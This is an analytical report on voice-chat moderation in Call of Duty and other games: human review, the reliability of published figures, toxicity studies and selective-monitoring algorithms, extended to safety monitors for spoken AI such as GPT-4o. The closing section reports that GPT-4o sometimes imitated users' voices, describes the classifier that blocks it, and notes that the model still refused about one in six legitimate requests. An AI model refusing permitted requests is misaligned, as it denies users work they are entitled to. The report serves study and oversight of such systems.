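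Modulate's case study describes ToxMod as sorting cases for Activision's human moderators. In late 2024, the technology site TechSpot likewise reported that moderators reviewed the flags and that Activision then warned or muted players, banning them only after repeated violations. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (2024) confirms that people handled some cases in Modern Warfare II, since it focuses on players who eventually came before a human moderator.

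Activision's own reports are less clear about human review. The *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (January 2024) credits both technology and human moderation. It also says that anyone "detected to have violated" the rules will face action, such as losing voice and text chat, but mentions no review between detection and action. *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) says ToxMod supplies detections to Activision's "enforcement systems". It mentions more automation in handling reports but not human moderators.

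Modulate told Ofcom that a ToxMod customer can have its moderators make the final call or let its systems ban the worst offenders automatically. Modulate's *Voice Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online* says that human moderators make the enforcement decisions in that game. None of the accounts of Call of Duty lists which penalties need a human decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the practice has changed since 2023. Olaizola Rosenblat's lobby scenario includes an automatic chat restriction, but it is fictional and so isn't evidence of the actual practice.

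Activision could reasonably automate its warnings and keep people in charge of mutes. A mistaken mute does more harm than a mistaken warning, which is briefly annoying, because it stops a player from coordinating with teammates in a game that depends on it.

Activision has not published how long it takes to penalise a player after a remark, although it has reported improvements. Its *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* of October 2024 credits research with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for "reduced time to moderation enforcement", and the 2025 report claims faster responses. Modulate told Ofcom that its flags arrive soon enough for a company to intervene during the same session, but Rock Paper Shotgun reported that the Call of Duty system would not detect offences in real time.

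How soon an abusive player is muted matters to the others in the match. If a player starts shouting abuse two minutes into a ten-minute match, a mute at minute four spares the others six minutes of it, while a mute an hour later can protect only players in later matches.

### The work of reviewing 8.3 million penalties

Activision sent more than 8 million warnings and imposed more than 8.3 million penalties in Black Ops 6 and Warzone between the launch of Black Ops 6 on 25 October 2024 and November 2025. These totals combine voice chat, text chat and usernames, which Activision doesn't report separately.

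If a person had spent two minutes on each penalty, including listening to the clip and recording a decision, the work would have taken about 277,000 hours. That would have required 184 full-time reviewers, each reviewing for 1,500 hours over the period.

| Assumption | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds per penalty | 69,000 | 46 |
| Two minutes per penalty | 277,000 | 184 |
| Five minutes per penalty | 692,000 | 461 |
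| Two minutes per penalty or warning | 543,000 | 362 |

Voice penalties alone would take fewer hours to review. A reviewer can judge an offensive username in seconds, and Activision's software already checks names when players create them. If a quarter of the penalties concerned speech, two minutes each would again come to about 69,000 hours. But the penalty total leaves out flags that reviewers rejected. If they had rejected half of all flags, the work would double. Even so, the publisher of one of the world's best-selling games could probably afford to review every voice penalty, so the total doesn't prove that Activision has automated the decisions.

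Reviewing them quickly is more difficult. Spread evenly over the period, 8.3 million penalties come to about 15 a minute, enough to keep 30 reviewers busy day and night. But play isn't spread evenly. If 45 cases a minute came in one evening, those 30 reviewers could still decide only 15 a minute. After an hour, 1,800 cases would be waiting, and the last would wait two hours. To act during the match, Activision would need enough reviewers for its busiest hour, and many of those reviewers would have little to do the next morning.

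Human review also exposes more people to abuse, since every reviewer who plays a clip hears it. Kowert (2026) notes in *Community codes of conduct as proactive intervention for toxicity in games* that moderators face potentially horrific material every day, reportedly with little mental health support from their employers.

It is unclear how many mistakes reviewers catch. Kowert and Woodwell reported that ToxMod was more than 99 percent accurate for severe offences, meaning that customers acted on 99 percent of the severe clips it flagged. The flags may nearly always have been right, or moderators who saw a high score may rarely have disagreed with it. A company could find out by adding harmless clips with false high scores to the queue and counting how many its reviewers approve for punishment.

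For Grand Theft Auto Online, Modulate reports precision above 98 percent, based on people checking a sample of flags each week. That figure doesn't measure recall, because reviewers don't see the clips the software fails to flag. As on Roblox, such high precision probably comes with more missed violations.

### Which game, which months, which measure

Activision and Modulate have reported several large improvements, but the figures come from different games and periods and often measure different things. GamesBeat's *How ToxMod's AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat* also reports some of the figures differently from Activision.

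| Period | Game and region | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, from August 2023 | Modern Warfare II and Warzone, North America | Exposure to toxic speech | Down 50% | GamesBeat |
| Trial, two months | Call of Duty | Exposure to toxic speech | Down 25% to 33% | Olaizola Rosenblat |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | Modern Warfare III, worldwide except Asia | Players exposed to severe abuse | Down about 50% | Activision |
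| After the November 2023 launch | Modern Warfare III, worldwide except Asia | Exposure to toxic speech | Down 25% | GamesBeat |
| January to October 2024 | Call of Duty, regions not broken down | Exposure to disruptive voice chat | Down 43% | Activision |
| June to October 2024 | Modern Warfare III and Warzone | Repeat offenders in voice chat | Down 67% | Activision |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | Black Ops 6 | Repeat offence rate | Down more than 43% | Activision |
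| December 2024 to November 2025 | Warzone | Repeat offence rate | Down 38% | Activision |

The accounts of the trial contradict one another. Olaizola Rosenblat's main text gives a reduction of 25 to 33 percent during the trial and about 50 percent after the launch of Modern Warfare III. Her summary instead dates the 50 percent reduction to late August to October, before that game came out. GamesBeat gives 50 percent for the trial and 25 percent for Modern Warfare III.

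The figures may differ partly because they measure different things. In Modern Warfare III, exposure to severe abuse could have halved while exposure to all toxic speech fell by a quarter. But this doesn't explain how the same trial produced both a 50 percent reduction and one of 25 to 33 percent. The 50 percent figure is more reliable for Modern Warfare III, where it comes directly from Activision.

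The two 43 percent reductions are unrelated, since one measures how many people encountered abuse and the other how often penalized players offended again. The 50 percent reduction also can't be combined with the later 43 percent to claim that exposure fell by more than 70 percent, because the 50 percent figure covers severe abuse and the 43 percent figure covers disruptive voice chat in general.

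Unlike everything published later, the trial had a control group. Modulate compared it with a treatment group, where moderators acted on ToxMod's flags, so a new map or a school holiday could not easily explain a difference between the two. Olaizola Rosenblat reports that player retention was 28 percent higher with voice moderation. If the companies assigned players to the groups at random, this is some of the best evidence that moderation helped, because a company can count returning players without relying on ToxMod.

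The fall in repeat offenders is weaker evidence that players have learned to behave better than it looks. Activision punishes abusive players by muting them, and muted players can't commit another voice offence, so some of the fall could last only as long as the mutes do. The mutes still protect other players in the meantime.

In August 2023, Activision reported that 20 percent of players did not reoffend after a first warning. By July 2024, it reported that 80 percent of those penalized for voice chat had not reoffended. The earlier figure comes from its older enforcement system, while the later one covers only voice penalties. The 80 percent figure also includes players penalized at any time since launch, so some may have had only days to reoffend.

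### Measuring abuse with the detector that punishes it

ToxMod supplies the flags that lead to penalties, and Activision appears to use the same flags to measure how much abuse remains. As with Roblox's warnings, the figures can therefore improve simply because players switch to words the software doesn't recognize.

Suppose players make 1,000 abusive remarks in a week and the detector catches 600. A year later they make 900, but they have learned to avoid the words it detects, so it catches only half, or 450. The company would measure a 25 percent drop in abuse, but actual abuse would have fallen by only 10 percent.

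The error can also go the other way. If Modulate improved the software to catch 80 percent of those 900 remarks, measured abuse would rise from 600 to 720 even though players behaved slightly better. Activision added French and German to its voice moderation in October 2024, and the results may also depend on which players it monitors. Without knowing whether the software, the threshold and the monitored group stayed the same, nobody can tell which way the published figures are wrong.

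Grand Theft Auto Online has the same problem. According to Modulate, the share of the game's players who broke the voice rules in a given week fell from 3.2 percent in an October 2023 pilot to 0.49 percent in late 2025. A drop that large probably reflects some real change, but both figures come from ToxMod.

PC Gamer's *AI in games might've just proven itself useful for a change* pointed out that Activision also has an interest in showing that it was right to use ToxMod. One figure in the 2025 report comes from outside the detector. Social media mentions of disruptive gameplay were 46 percent lower in early 2025 than in the previous five months. But those months included the release of Black Ops 6, when people were probably posting more about the game in general, and the mentions may not have been about speech at all.

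Activision could check its results by paying people to listen to randomly chosen conversations, including ones that ToxMod never flagged, and count the instances of abuse. It would need a large sample because severe abuse is rare. Asking players after a match whether anyone had abused them would be cheaper and avoid recording more speech.

### Players who hear abuse and don't report it

Player reports could also provide an independent count, but most players don't report the bad behavior they encounter. In January 2024, Activision said that "only 1 in 5 users reported" the behavior its voice moderation had found. This is higher than the 8 percent that Modulate cites from the Anti-Defamation League, but much lower than the 85 percent of players who, according to Kowert's review, say they use reporting tools. The figures are compatible if most players have reported somebody at some point but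 don't report most incidents.

Activision's wording could mean either that a fifth of the listeners made a report or that a fifth of the incidents received one. If five people hear each slur and each has an independent one-in-five chance of reporting it, Activision will receive at least one report for about two-thirds of slurs. If only one slur in five gets any report, each of the five listeners has about a 4 percent chance of reporting it. In Modulate's case study, player reports dealt with only a small fraction of violations, which supports the second reading.

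Activision could take the cases of abuse that players reported and moderators confirmed, and count how many ToxMod had already flagged. If ToxMod had flagged 60 of 100 confirmed cases, its recall would be about 60 percent for the kind of speech people report. Activision has published only the share of ToxMod's detections that players also reported, which doesn't measure how much ToxMod missed.

Listeners may stay silent because each expects someone else to act, which is known as the bystander effect. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, apply this idea to League of Legends, a game where teams of strangers form for one match and then separate. They note that reports become more common when somebody in the match asks for them. Windows Central's *Activision releases a disruptive behavior progress report* describes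 research by Activision that also considered the bystander effect. The research found that players can also report too much, because they favor their own side and are hostile to the other.

Many players doubt that a report will achieve anything. For *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026) surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19. Players wanted revenge on the person who had annoyed them and a better community in the long run. Whether they expected a report to achieve either goal depended on the developer's reputation, its openness about the process, and whether its standards matched their own.

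Yin and colleagues analyze this using expectancy-value theory, in which motivation depends on how much people want an outcome and how likely they think it is. A player who badly wants an abuser banned may still not spend 20 seconds on a report they feel sure will be ignored. The study may understate this discouragement because it recruited only people with experience of reporting systems. It also included no one under 18, so it can't show why children don't report abuse.

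Kowert's review adds that some players suspect companies of going easy on offenders because offenders are also paying customers. Others have seen people abuse the reporting system, and League of Legends players admit to reporting teammates for playing badly. In 2023 Activision added a rule against malicious reporting, which could discourage such abuse but might also worry an honest player who isn't sure what they heard.

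A reply can give players a reason to report again. By January 2024, Activision had begun thanking players for reports and said it hoped to tell them when it acted. Almost two years later, it announced that players would soon get an immediate confirmation and a second notice once it had processed the report "in accordance with our internal policies". As described, the second notice wouldn't show whether Activision had punished anyone, so players who already suspect the company of ignoring reports could take it as evidence that they are right. Xbox, by contrast, tells players whether it took action on a voice report.

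### What hearing abuse does to players

Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025), in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (PLOS ONE), used ToxMod's flags to study the listeners. Morrier and Alvarez work at Caltech and Mahmassani at Activision, which supplied the data. The data cover 10 November to 10 December 2023 and include about 4.5 million players in 4.2 million matches of Team Deathmatch, a Modern Warfare III mode in which two teams compete for the most kills.

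Simply comparing players who heard abuse with players who didn't would be misleading. A frustrating match can make one player swear and another stop for the night, even if the swearing didn't cause anyone to leave. Players also provoke each other, and friends may team up because they enjoy insulting people. The researchers couldn't ethically expose people to abuse at random, so they looked for something that changed a player's chance of hearing it but was otherwise unrelated to how the player behaved afterward.

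For each match, they calculated how often ToxMod had flagged each of the other participants in earlier matches without the player in question. They added these shares together to get a score, *z*, for how abusive those participants were likely to be. Economists call such a score an instrumental variable. Nothing that happened in the current match can affect it, because it uses only earlier matches that didn't include the player.

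The method then compares two changes that go with a higher *z*. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

$$\text{effect of exposure} = \frac{\text{extra hours before the next match, per unit of } z}{\text{extra exposure to abuse, per unit of } z}$$

Suppose that players who happen to be matched with more abusive players hear abuse in an extra 1 percent of their matches, and take an average of 0.2 hours longer to start another match. If abuse is the only reason for the delay, that 1 percent of matches accounts for all of it, so each exposure delays a player by 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 hours. The study also compares each player with their own average, so that players who habitually take longer to return don't distort the result.

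| Who was abusive | Extra hours before next match, after a win | After a loss | Rise in chance of using toxic language, in a win | In a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent | 24.1 | 60.7 | 5.5 points | 13.8 points |
| A teammate | 17.0 | 16.2 | 7.8 points | 8.5 points |
| A teammate the game had assigned | 23.0 | 17.9 | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| A teammate the player had chosen | No clear effect | No clear effect | 59.9 points | 69.5 points |

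The gap before a player's next match was normally about four hours on average, so these delays are very large. They are averages, though, and a minority of players taking long breaks could account for them. If nine players in ten returned as usual and the tenth took a week off, the average delay would be about 17 hours, close to the estimate for teammates.

Abuse also spread from player to player. ToxMod normally flagged fewer than one player in 1,000 per match. Hearing abuse from an opponent during a loss raised a player's chance of being flagged by nearly 14 percentage points, which Morrier and colleagues interpret as retaliation. Among friends who had chosen to play together, the increase was 60 to 70 points. For both friends and assigned teammates, the study's regression results show a larger increase when the team lost than when it won, although its summary table swaps these figures.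 The estimate for friends deserves more caution because players may choose different friends to play with when they are in the mood to trade insults.

The largest weakness in the data is that 34.6 percent of the remarks ToxMod flagged have no record of who heard them. The problem began a week after the game's launch, and on most later days it affected between 35 and 65 percent of flagged remarks. The researchers argue that the gaps were probably random, since the proportions of abuse from teammates and opponents stayed about the same after the problem began. They expect the gaps to have lowered their estimates only slightly, if at all.

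Random gaps could instead make the estimates too high. In the example above, if the records captured only 65 percent of exposures, the 1 percent increase would appear as 0.65 percent. The delay would still be 0.2 hours, because Activision knows when everybody returned. Dividing 0.2 by 0.0065 gives 31 hours instead of the true 20. If the study counted the missing exposures as no exposure, a similar correction would reduce its 61-hour estimate to about 40 hours, which is still a long absence.

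The published coefficients raise another doubt. After a loss, adding one opponent whom ToxMod had flagged in every earlier match is associated with an average delay of about 32 minutes, and adding one such teammate is associated with almost the same delay. Each final estimate is the delay divided by the increase in recorded exposure. That increase was only 0.8 percentage points for the opponent and 3.3 for the teammate, so the estimate for opponents is much larger.

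Abuse from an opponent may be nearly four times as upsetting. But players who are often abusive may also cheat or play unpleasantly, which could drive others away even if the abusive players never spoke. The study's estimate of the harm from speech would then include some of the harm done by other behavior. The researchers assume this doesn't happen and acknowledge that they can't test that assumption.

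Their records also make exposure look much rarer than Modulate's case study does. An earlier version of the research, *Uncovering the Effect of Toxicity on Player Engagement and its Propagation* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024), includes complete data for a random selection of matches in March and April 2024. Players heard flagged speech from a teammate in about 0.08 percent of matches and from an opponent in about 0.03 percent, or roughly one match in 900 combined. At that rate, a player would have to play about 260 matches to have a one-in-four chance of hearing any. Yet Modulate reported that at least a quarter of players in the trial's control group encountered severe harassment.

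The two sources cover different games and may use different thresholds and definitions of exposure. In its study of Grand Theft Auto Online, Modulate counted players as exposed if they were in the same session as an abusive player, whether or not they heard anything. If it used a similar definition in the Call of Duty trial, the reported reductions in "exposure" would partly reflect players who had heard no abuse.

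That Grand Theft Auto study also linked abuse to leaving the game, but less convincingly. Players had anger scores up to 50 percent higher after abuse, and players with high anger scores were up to 50 percent more likely to log off within 15 minutes. Modulate concluded that abuse makes "rage quitting" up to 50 percent more likely. That doesn't follow, because a score that rises 50 percent may still be low, and Modulate itself describes the analysis as correlational.

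Morrier and colleagues used their results to suggest where a company should focus its moderation. To keep people playing, it should start with abuse from opponents and could largely ignore abuse among friends, which had no clear effect on when players returned. To stop abuse from spreading, it should start with abuse among friends. A company that cared only about engagement might therefore leave alone a group of friends who encouraged each other's abuse, even if strangers on the same team could hear it.

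## Choosing which players to monitor in Call of Duty

A company has to analyze voice chat to find abusive speech that players don't report, and that costs money. Players of the virtual reality game Among Us VR produce nearly 50,000 hours of voice chat a month, according to Modulate's *Schell Games Elevates Player Safety with ToxMod*. Modulate's public price list, *Pay by the hour*, includes software that looks for up to ten kinds of behavior at $0.75 per hour of audio. At that price, analyzing all of the game's voice chat would cost about $37,500 a month. Large customers can get discounts, but Pappas told Olaizola Rosenblat in 2025 that cost was still a barrier and that studios kept asking whether there was a cheaper way.

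Operators can save money by monitoring only some players. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) tests ways of choosing them, using ToxMod's flags from Team Deathmatch in the first month of Modern Warfare III. The data cover 8.8 million players and about 207 million player-matches, where a player-match is one player in one match. ToxMod flagged the player's speech in about 77,000 player-matches, or 0.0372 percent. An operator who picked player-matches at random would have to monitor about 2,700, on average, to find one flag.

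### When monitoring is worth the cost

In the study, the operator decides at the start of each match whether to monitor a player for the whole match. Catching an abusive player is worth 1, and monitoring anyone costs *c*. The operator therefore gains 1 − *c* by monitoring a player who turns out to be abusive, loses *c* by monitoring one who doesn't, and gains or loses nothing by not monitoring. If *p* is the probability that the player will be abusive, the average gain from monitoring is:

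$$p(1-c) - (1-p)c = p - c$$

Monitoring is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*. An operator willing to monitor up to 1,000 player-matches to catch one offender would set *c* at 0.001 and monitor any player whose chance of being abusive was above one in 1,000.

On the day a game launches, the operator doesn't know these probabilities and can learn them only by monitoring. Suppose the first few hundred people who play alone are all polite. If the operator then stopped monitoring them, it would never find out whether those few hundred were typical of people who play alone. It therefore has to monitor some players who seem unlikely to be abusive, to improve its later decisions. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler who wants to find the machine that pays best has to spend some money on unfamiliar ones.

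The researchers used an algorithm called LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, had developed for choosing news stories to show to readers. It monitors a player if:

$$x'\hat{\theta} + \delta\sqrt{x'(X'X+I)^{-1}x} > c, \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta} = (X'X+I)^{-1}X'y$$

- *x* is a column of facts about the player before the match, such as skill level. The mark in *x′* turns the column into a row.
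- *X* is a table of the same facts for every player-match monitored so far, with one row for each. In *X′*, the rows and columns change places.
- *y* is a column of results, with 1 for each monitored player-match that ToxMod flagged and 0 for the others.
- *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It keeps the estimates stable when there is little data.
- The power −1 means a matrix inverse, which does the job of division.
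- *θ̂* is the list of estimated weights, one for each fact, so *x′θ̂* is the estimated probability of abuse.
- The square root measures how uncertain that estimate is.
- *δ* sets how much the operator is willing to spend on learning, and *c* is the cost of monitoring.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator uses a single fact about each player, which is 1 for anyone playing with friends. It has monitored 9,999 such players, and ToxMod has flagged eight. *X′X* is then 9,999, and adding *I* makes it 10,000. The estimated probability is 8 / 10,000 = 0.0008, and the uncertainty is 1 / √10,000 = 0.01. With *δ* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.001, the total is 0.0008 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0013. This is more than *c*, so the operator monitors the next player who has joined with friends, even though the estimated probability alone is less than *c*.

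If the operator has monitored 999,999 such players and ToxMod has flagged 800, the estimate is still 0.0008, but the uncertainty is only 0.001. The total is now 0.00085, so the operator stops monitoring them.

### Eight facts about a player

The researchers chose eight predictors that earlier studies had linked to abuse and that a company can observe before a match. They also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each predictor changes the odds of a flag when the others stay the same.

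| Predictor | Link with ToxMod's flags |
|---|---|
| Skill level | Slightly more flags for better players |
| Average skill gap with opponents | Slightly fewer flags when the gap is wide |
| Average skill gap with teammates | No consistent link |
| Whether any teammate belongs to the player's party | Odds 4.8 times as high |
| Share of teammates who belong to the party | Odds double between none and all |
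| Matches already played in the session | No consistent link |
| Reports against the player in the last 24 hours | Odds 29% higher for each report |
| Reports by the player in the last 24 hours | Odds 3% higher for each report |

Being in a party, a group of people who have chosen to play together, was by far the strongest sign that ToxMod would flag a player. The researchers found no consistent evidence that people became more abusive late in a long session, although they had expected this.

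They compared LinUCB with two simpler algorithms that rely on each player's past behavior. One monitors every player for a fixed number of matches and continues only with those whose speech ToxMod flags during that period. The other monitors a random share of player-matches, plus every later match of any player ToxMod flags. The second algorithm usually did better than the first.

### Monitoring a third of the game

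The researchers ran each algorithm on the stored data and hid the results for any player-match it did not select for monitoring. When LinUCB monitored 10 percent of player-matches, it caught 32 percent of the flagged cases, compared with 22 percent for the random version. When it monitored 30 percent, it caught 72 percent, compared with 48 percent for the random version. This was its largest lead, which the published version of the study, *Bandit Algorithms for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, reports as an improvement of 51.5 percent.

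The last two columns in the table below are calculated from these results, assuming that everyone speaks for two minutes per match and that analysis costs $0.75 an hour. Under these assumptions, analyzing each additional 10% of player-matches would cost about $518,000. Activision's real costs are not public.

| Share monitored | Caught by LinUCB | Caught using past behavior | Extra cases from the last tenth | Cost of each extra case |
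|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 22% | 24,700 | $21 |
| 20% | 55% | 36% | 17,700 | $29 |
| 30% | 72% | 48% | 13,300 | $39 |
| 40% | 80% | 58% | 6,200 | $83 |
| 50% | 85% | 66% | 3,600 | $146 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,600 | $323 |

In *CalTech x Activision Research*, an article on Modulate's website, Mark F. (2025) concludes that companies should monitor players strategically instead of monitoring everyone. Whether that is right for a company depends on how much it values catching the cases that strategic monitoring would miss. Monitoring everyone still finds the most abuse, and some companies may think $323 is a reasonable price for catching a serious threat.

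Even in the best tenth of player-matches, which LinUCB selected, only about one in 840 was flagged. An operator would therefore still be analyzing the speech of hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong for each person who had.

The additional cases fall sharply after 30 percent, probably because of the parties. In 33.6 percent of player-matches, the player had at least one party member on the team. If their odds of a flag were 4.8 times as high as other players', they would account for about 71 percent of flags:

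$$\frac{0.336 \times 4.8}{0.336 \times 4.8 + 0.664} \approx 0.71$$

Allowing for the higher odds in larger parties brings this to about 75 percent. The calculation is rough because it ignores the other predictors, but it suggests that a company could get most of LinUCB's benefit by monitoring everyone who plays with friends. The study didn't test this rule, which is much simpler than LinUCB.

It also doesn't show that past behavior is a poor guide. Monitoring a random 10 percent of player-matches would catch about 10 percent of cases, so an algorithm that catches 22 percent by following earlier offenders is clearly finding repeat offenders. It had little time to find them, because players averaged only about 24 matches each. If Activision muted some players after their first offense, those players would also have had less chance to offend again. LinUCB also used recent reports against a player,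 which are a sign of past behavior. An algorithm that combined all eight predictors with a player's earlier flags might do better than either approach.

### Abuse the flags don't record

All these percentages are shares of what ToxMod flagged. If ToxMod would flag 60 of every 100 abusive players it monitored, and LinUCB sent it 72 percent of those 60, the operator would catch about 43. The study can't measure abuse that ToxMod fails to recognize. An algorithm that learns from ToxMod's flags will also tend to direct monitoring toward the kinds of abuse ToxMod already finds.

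People who play with friends may also talk more. If they speak three times as much as people who play alone, they could be flagged more often without being any ruder per minute of speech. The savings would also be smaller than they look, because the study treats every player-match as equally expensive to monitor. With that threefold difference in speech, monitoring 30 percent of player-matches, all involving friends, would mean analyzing 54 percent of the speech.

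The data come from one mode of one game in its first month, when many players were still new to it. ToxMod then worked only in English, though by October 2024 Activision was also reporting results for Spanish and Portuguese speakers, according to Windows Central. Friends may behave differently in other languages or in games that depend less on teamwork. The figures also depend heavily on which matches a sample includes. A study of listeners by Morrier and colleagues covered the same mode and month, but about 0.08 percent of the player-matches in its sample were flagged, more than twice the rate in these data.

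The algorithm also gives every flagged player-match the same value, whether the player shouted one obscenity or threatened someone for ten minutes. Since abuse among friends had no clear effect on when players returned, an operator that wanted to keep people playing might end up spending most of its budget on groups of friends who are least bothered by each other's insults. However, an operator can't tell whom players insult just from knowing that they joined with friends, and friends can also gang up on a stranger.

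### Who gets monitored more closely

Monitoring innocent players in more matches creates more chances to flag them wrongly. Suppose software wrongly flags a harmless player in one of every 10,000 monitored matches. A polite player who always plays with friends and is monitored in all 1,000 of their matches has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag. An equally polite player monitored in 50 matches has a 0.5 percent chance. Requiring a human to listen before any penalty would protect both players, though a stranger would still hear more of the first player's conversations.

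The use of player reports is harder to defend. Kocielnik, Li and colleagues (2024) examined a week of Modern Warfare II reports in *Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games*. Human moderators reviewed about 14 percent of the reports and found that only 8 percent of those needed action. The reports covered cheating and offensive usernames as well as speech, so an accusation of cheating could lead to closer monitoring of what a player says. Kwak and colleagues found that League of Legends players report teammates and opponents differently, so a report partly reflects whether the two players were on the same team.

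Reporting abuse also makes the reporter slightly more likely to be monitored. The researchers included this predictor because people who encounter abuse often become abusive. Even if that is true on average, a target who reports five harassers in one evening has done what the company asked. If players learned that reporting made them more likely to be monitored, fewer would report. Leaving out this weak predictor would probably reduce accuracy very little.

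This system benefits people who abuse strangers while playing alone, because the algorithm monitors solo players less. Once its formula rules out a type of player, it collects no new evidence about that type, so the operator might not notice if solo players became more abusive six months later. The daily updates in the study don't solve this, because they use only the player-matches the algorithm has chosen to monitor.

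Operators could avoid this by also monitoring a small random sample. A random one percent of the player-matches in the study would contain about 770 flagged cases, enough to reveal a large change. The sample would also give an unbiased estimate of how common abuse is. The tenth of player-matches that LinUCB chose had about three times the overall rate of flags, so a company that switched from monitoring everyone to monitoring selectively could seem to have a sudden rise in abuse.

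### Before a conversation with an AI

An operator of spoken AI could also decide, before conversations begin, which ones to analyze most closely. But the best predictor in Call of Duty can't help when a user is alone with the AI, because no one else is there to file a report.

The operator knows a good deal about the account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the company estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the age the user has given. OpenAI describes using these signals to turn on protections for teenagers, not to choose conversations to monitor, but they would all be available before a user says anything. The operator would also know which model the user was about to talk to. A newly released model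 creates the same problem as a newly released game, since no one yet knows which users or subjects will cause trouble.

Choosing whom to monitor by the topics they have discussed would raise a more serious privacy problem than choosing by a player's skill level. If someone once discussed depression, the operator might examine all their later conversations, including ones about work or family. But ignoring past conversations could leave a person in danger without help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company was researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

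Users also need a way to correct mistakes. If OpenAI's age prediction moves an adult's account to the version for teenagers, the user gets an email and can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Mistakes about who needs closer monitoring are harder to correct, because no document can prove that a user doesn't need it.

Cost gives operators of spoken AI less reason to leave conversations unchecked, because they already process everything the user says. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card describes checking both sides of the conversation as it happens. Operators may still have to choose which conversations get slower analysis or a human reviewer, but they can base that choice on what the user and the AI have already said.

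### Rare and severe harm

The rule in the Call of Duty study can allow for severity. If *w* is how bad the harm would be, the operator should monitor when:

$$w \times p > c$$

Suppose one conversation has a 1 percent chance of mild profanity, with a weight of 1, and another has a 0.01 percent chance of encouraging suicide, with a weight of 1,000. If monitoring each conversation costs 0.005, an operator that counted all harms equally would monitor only the first. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so an operator using the weights would monitor both and give priority to the second.

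*p* is hard to estimate for rare harms. If a severe harm occurs in one conversation in a million, an operator that monitors a million conversations may see one case or none. With so few real cases, a single false alarm with a weight of 1,000 could redirect much of the monitoring to people who happen to resemble the user who was wrongly flagged. The weights also depend on judging severity correctly, and OpenAI found that some content got past its blocks because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was.

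Learning from player reports or ToxMod's flags would not help with some of the worst harms. Modulate notes that players almost never report grooming or radicalization, because victims don't realize what is happening until much later. The study of listeners lists the six types of content that ToxMod detected in Modern Warfare III that month. They include hate speech, violent speech and sexual vulgarity, but not grooming or radicalization, so LinUCB had no examples of either to learn from.

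A detection rate that seems good for insults can be too low for severe harm. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. If OpenAI had monitored only some users and caught 72 percent of these cases, the share of flagged abuse that LinUCB caught at 30 percent coverage, it would have missed more than 330,000 people a week.

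For harms like these, an operator should run a cheap check on every conversation and the more expensive analysis only on selected ones. Modulate's list price for live English transcription is $0.05 an hour, one-fifteenth of its price for the fuller analysis. Transcribing all the audio would therefore cost less than fully analyzing a tenth of it, but would miss danger that is audible only in a person's voice.

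## OpenAI's spoken models from GPT-4o to GPT-Live

A transcript would also have missed a fault that OpenAI found in 2024 while testing GPT-4o, the speech-to-speech model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. On rare occasions, the model imitated the user's voice. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model suddenly says "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's.

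A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card in August 2024 and the GPT-Live card in July 2026. Between those dates, ChatGPT's voice mode went from taking turns to listening and speaking at the same time, which left fewer natural moments for a safety check.

### Imitating the user's voice

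OpenAI linked some of the imitations to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as a cough or background noise picked up when somebody talked to ChatGPT while driving.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on replies spoken in the voice it was supposed to use. It also built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one while the model is generating speech. If the two don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

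In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. Its precision was 96 percent in English and 95 percent in other languages. These results are far better than Roblox's for abusive speech, but the task is much easier because the classifier compares a sound with a known voice and doesn't have to interpret the speaker's meaning.

OpenAI did not publish the number of test clips. If there were only 100 imitations and the classifier caught them all, its true miss rate could still be up to about 3 percent. As with Roblox's figures, the precision also depends on how common violations, in this case imitations, were in the test. If they made up half of the clips, 96 percent precision would imply a false positive rate of about 4 percent. If GPT-4o imitated someone in one conversation in 10,000, a classifier with that false positive rate would cut off more than 400 innocent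 conversations for each real case.

The live system presumably did better, since few people would keep using a product that disconnected them so often. But OpenAI acknowledged that the system was disconnecting more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. With the same mix of clips, the one-point difference in precision would mean about a quarter more false alarms.

### Identifying speakers, and trouble with noise

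OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people by their voices, but to name the source of famous quotations. For example, it could attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln, whoever was speaking. An early version refused 83 percent of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98 percent. The share of legitimate requests it answered rose from 70 to 83 percent, so the released version still refused about one in six.

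OpenAI also tested how the model answered questions about speakers' traits. It wanted the model to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence and to answer cautiously about an accent. Accuracy on these questions rose from 60 to 84 percent. These limits apply to what the model tells users. A separate safety monitor might still need to notice when a speaker sounds like a child or is crying.

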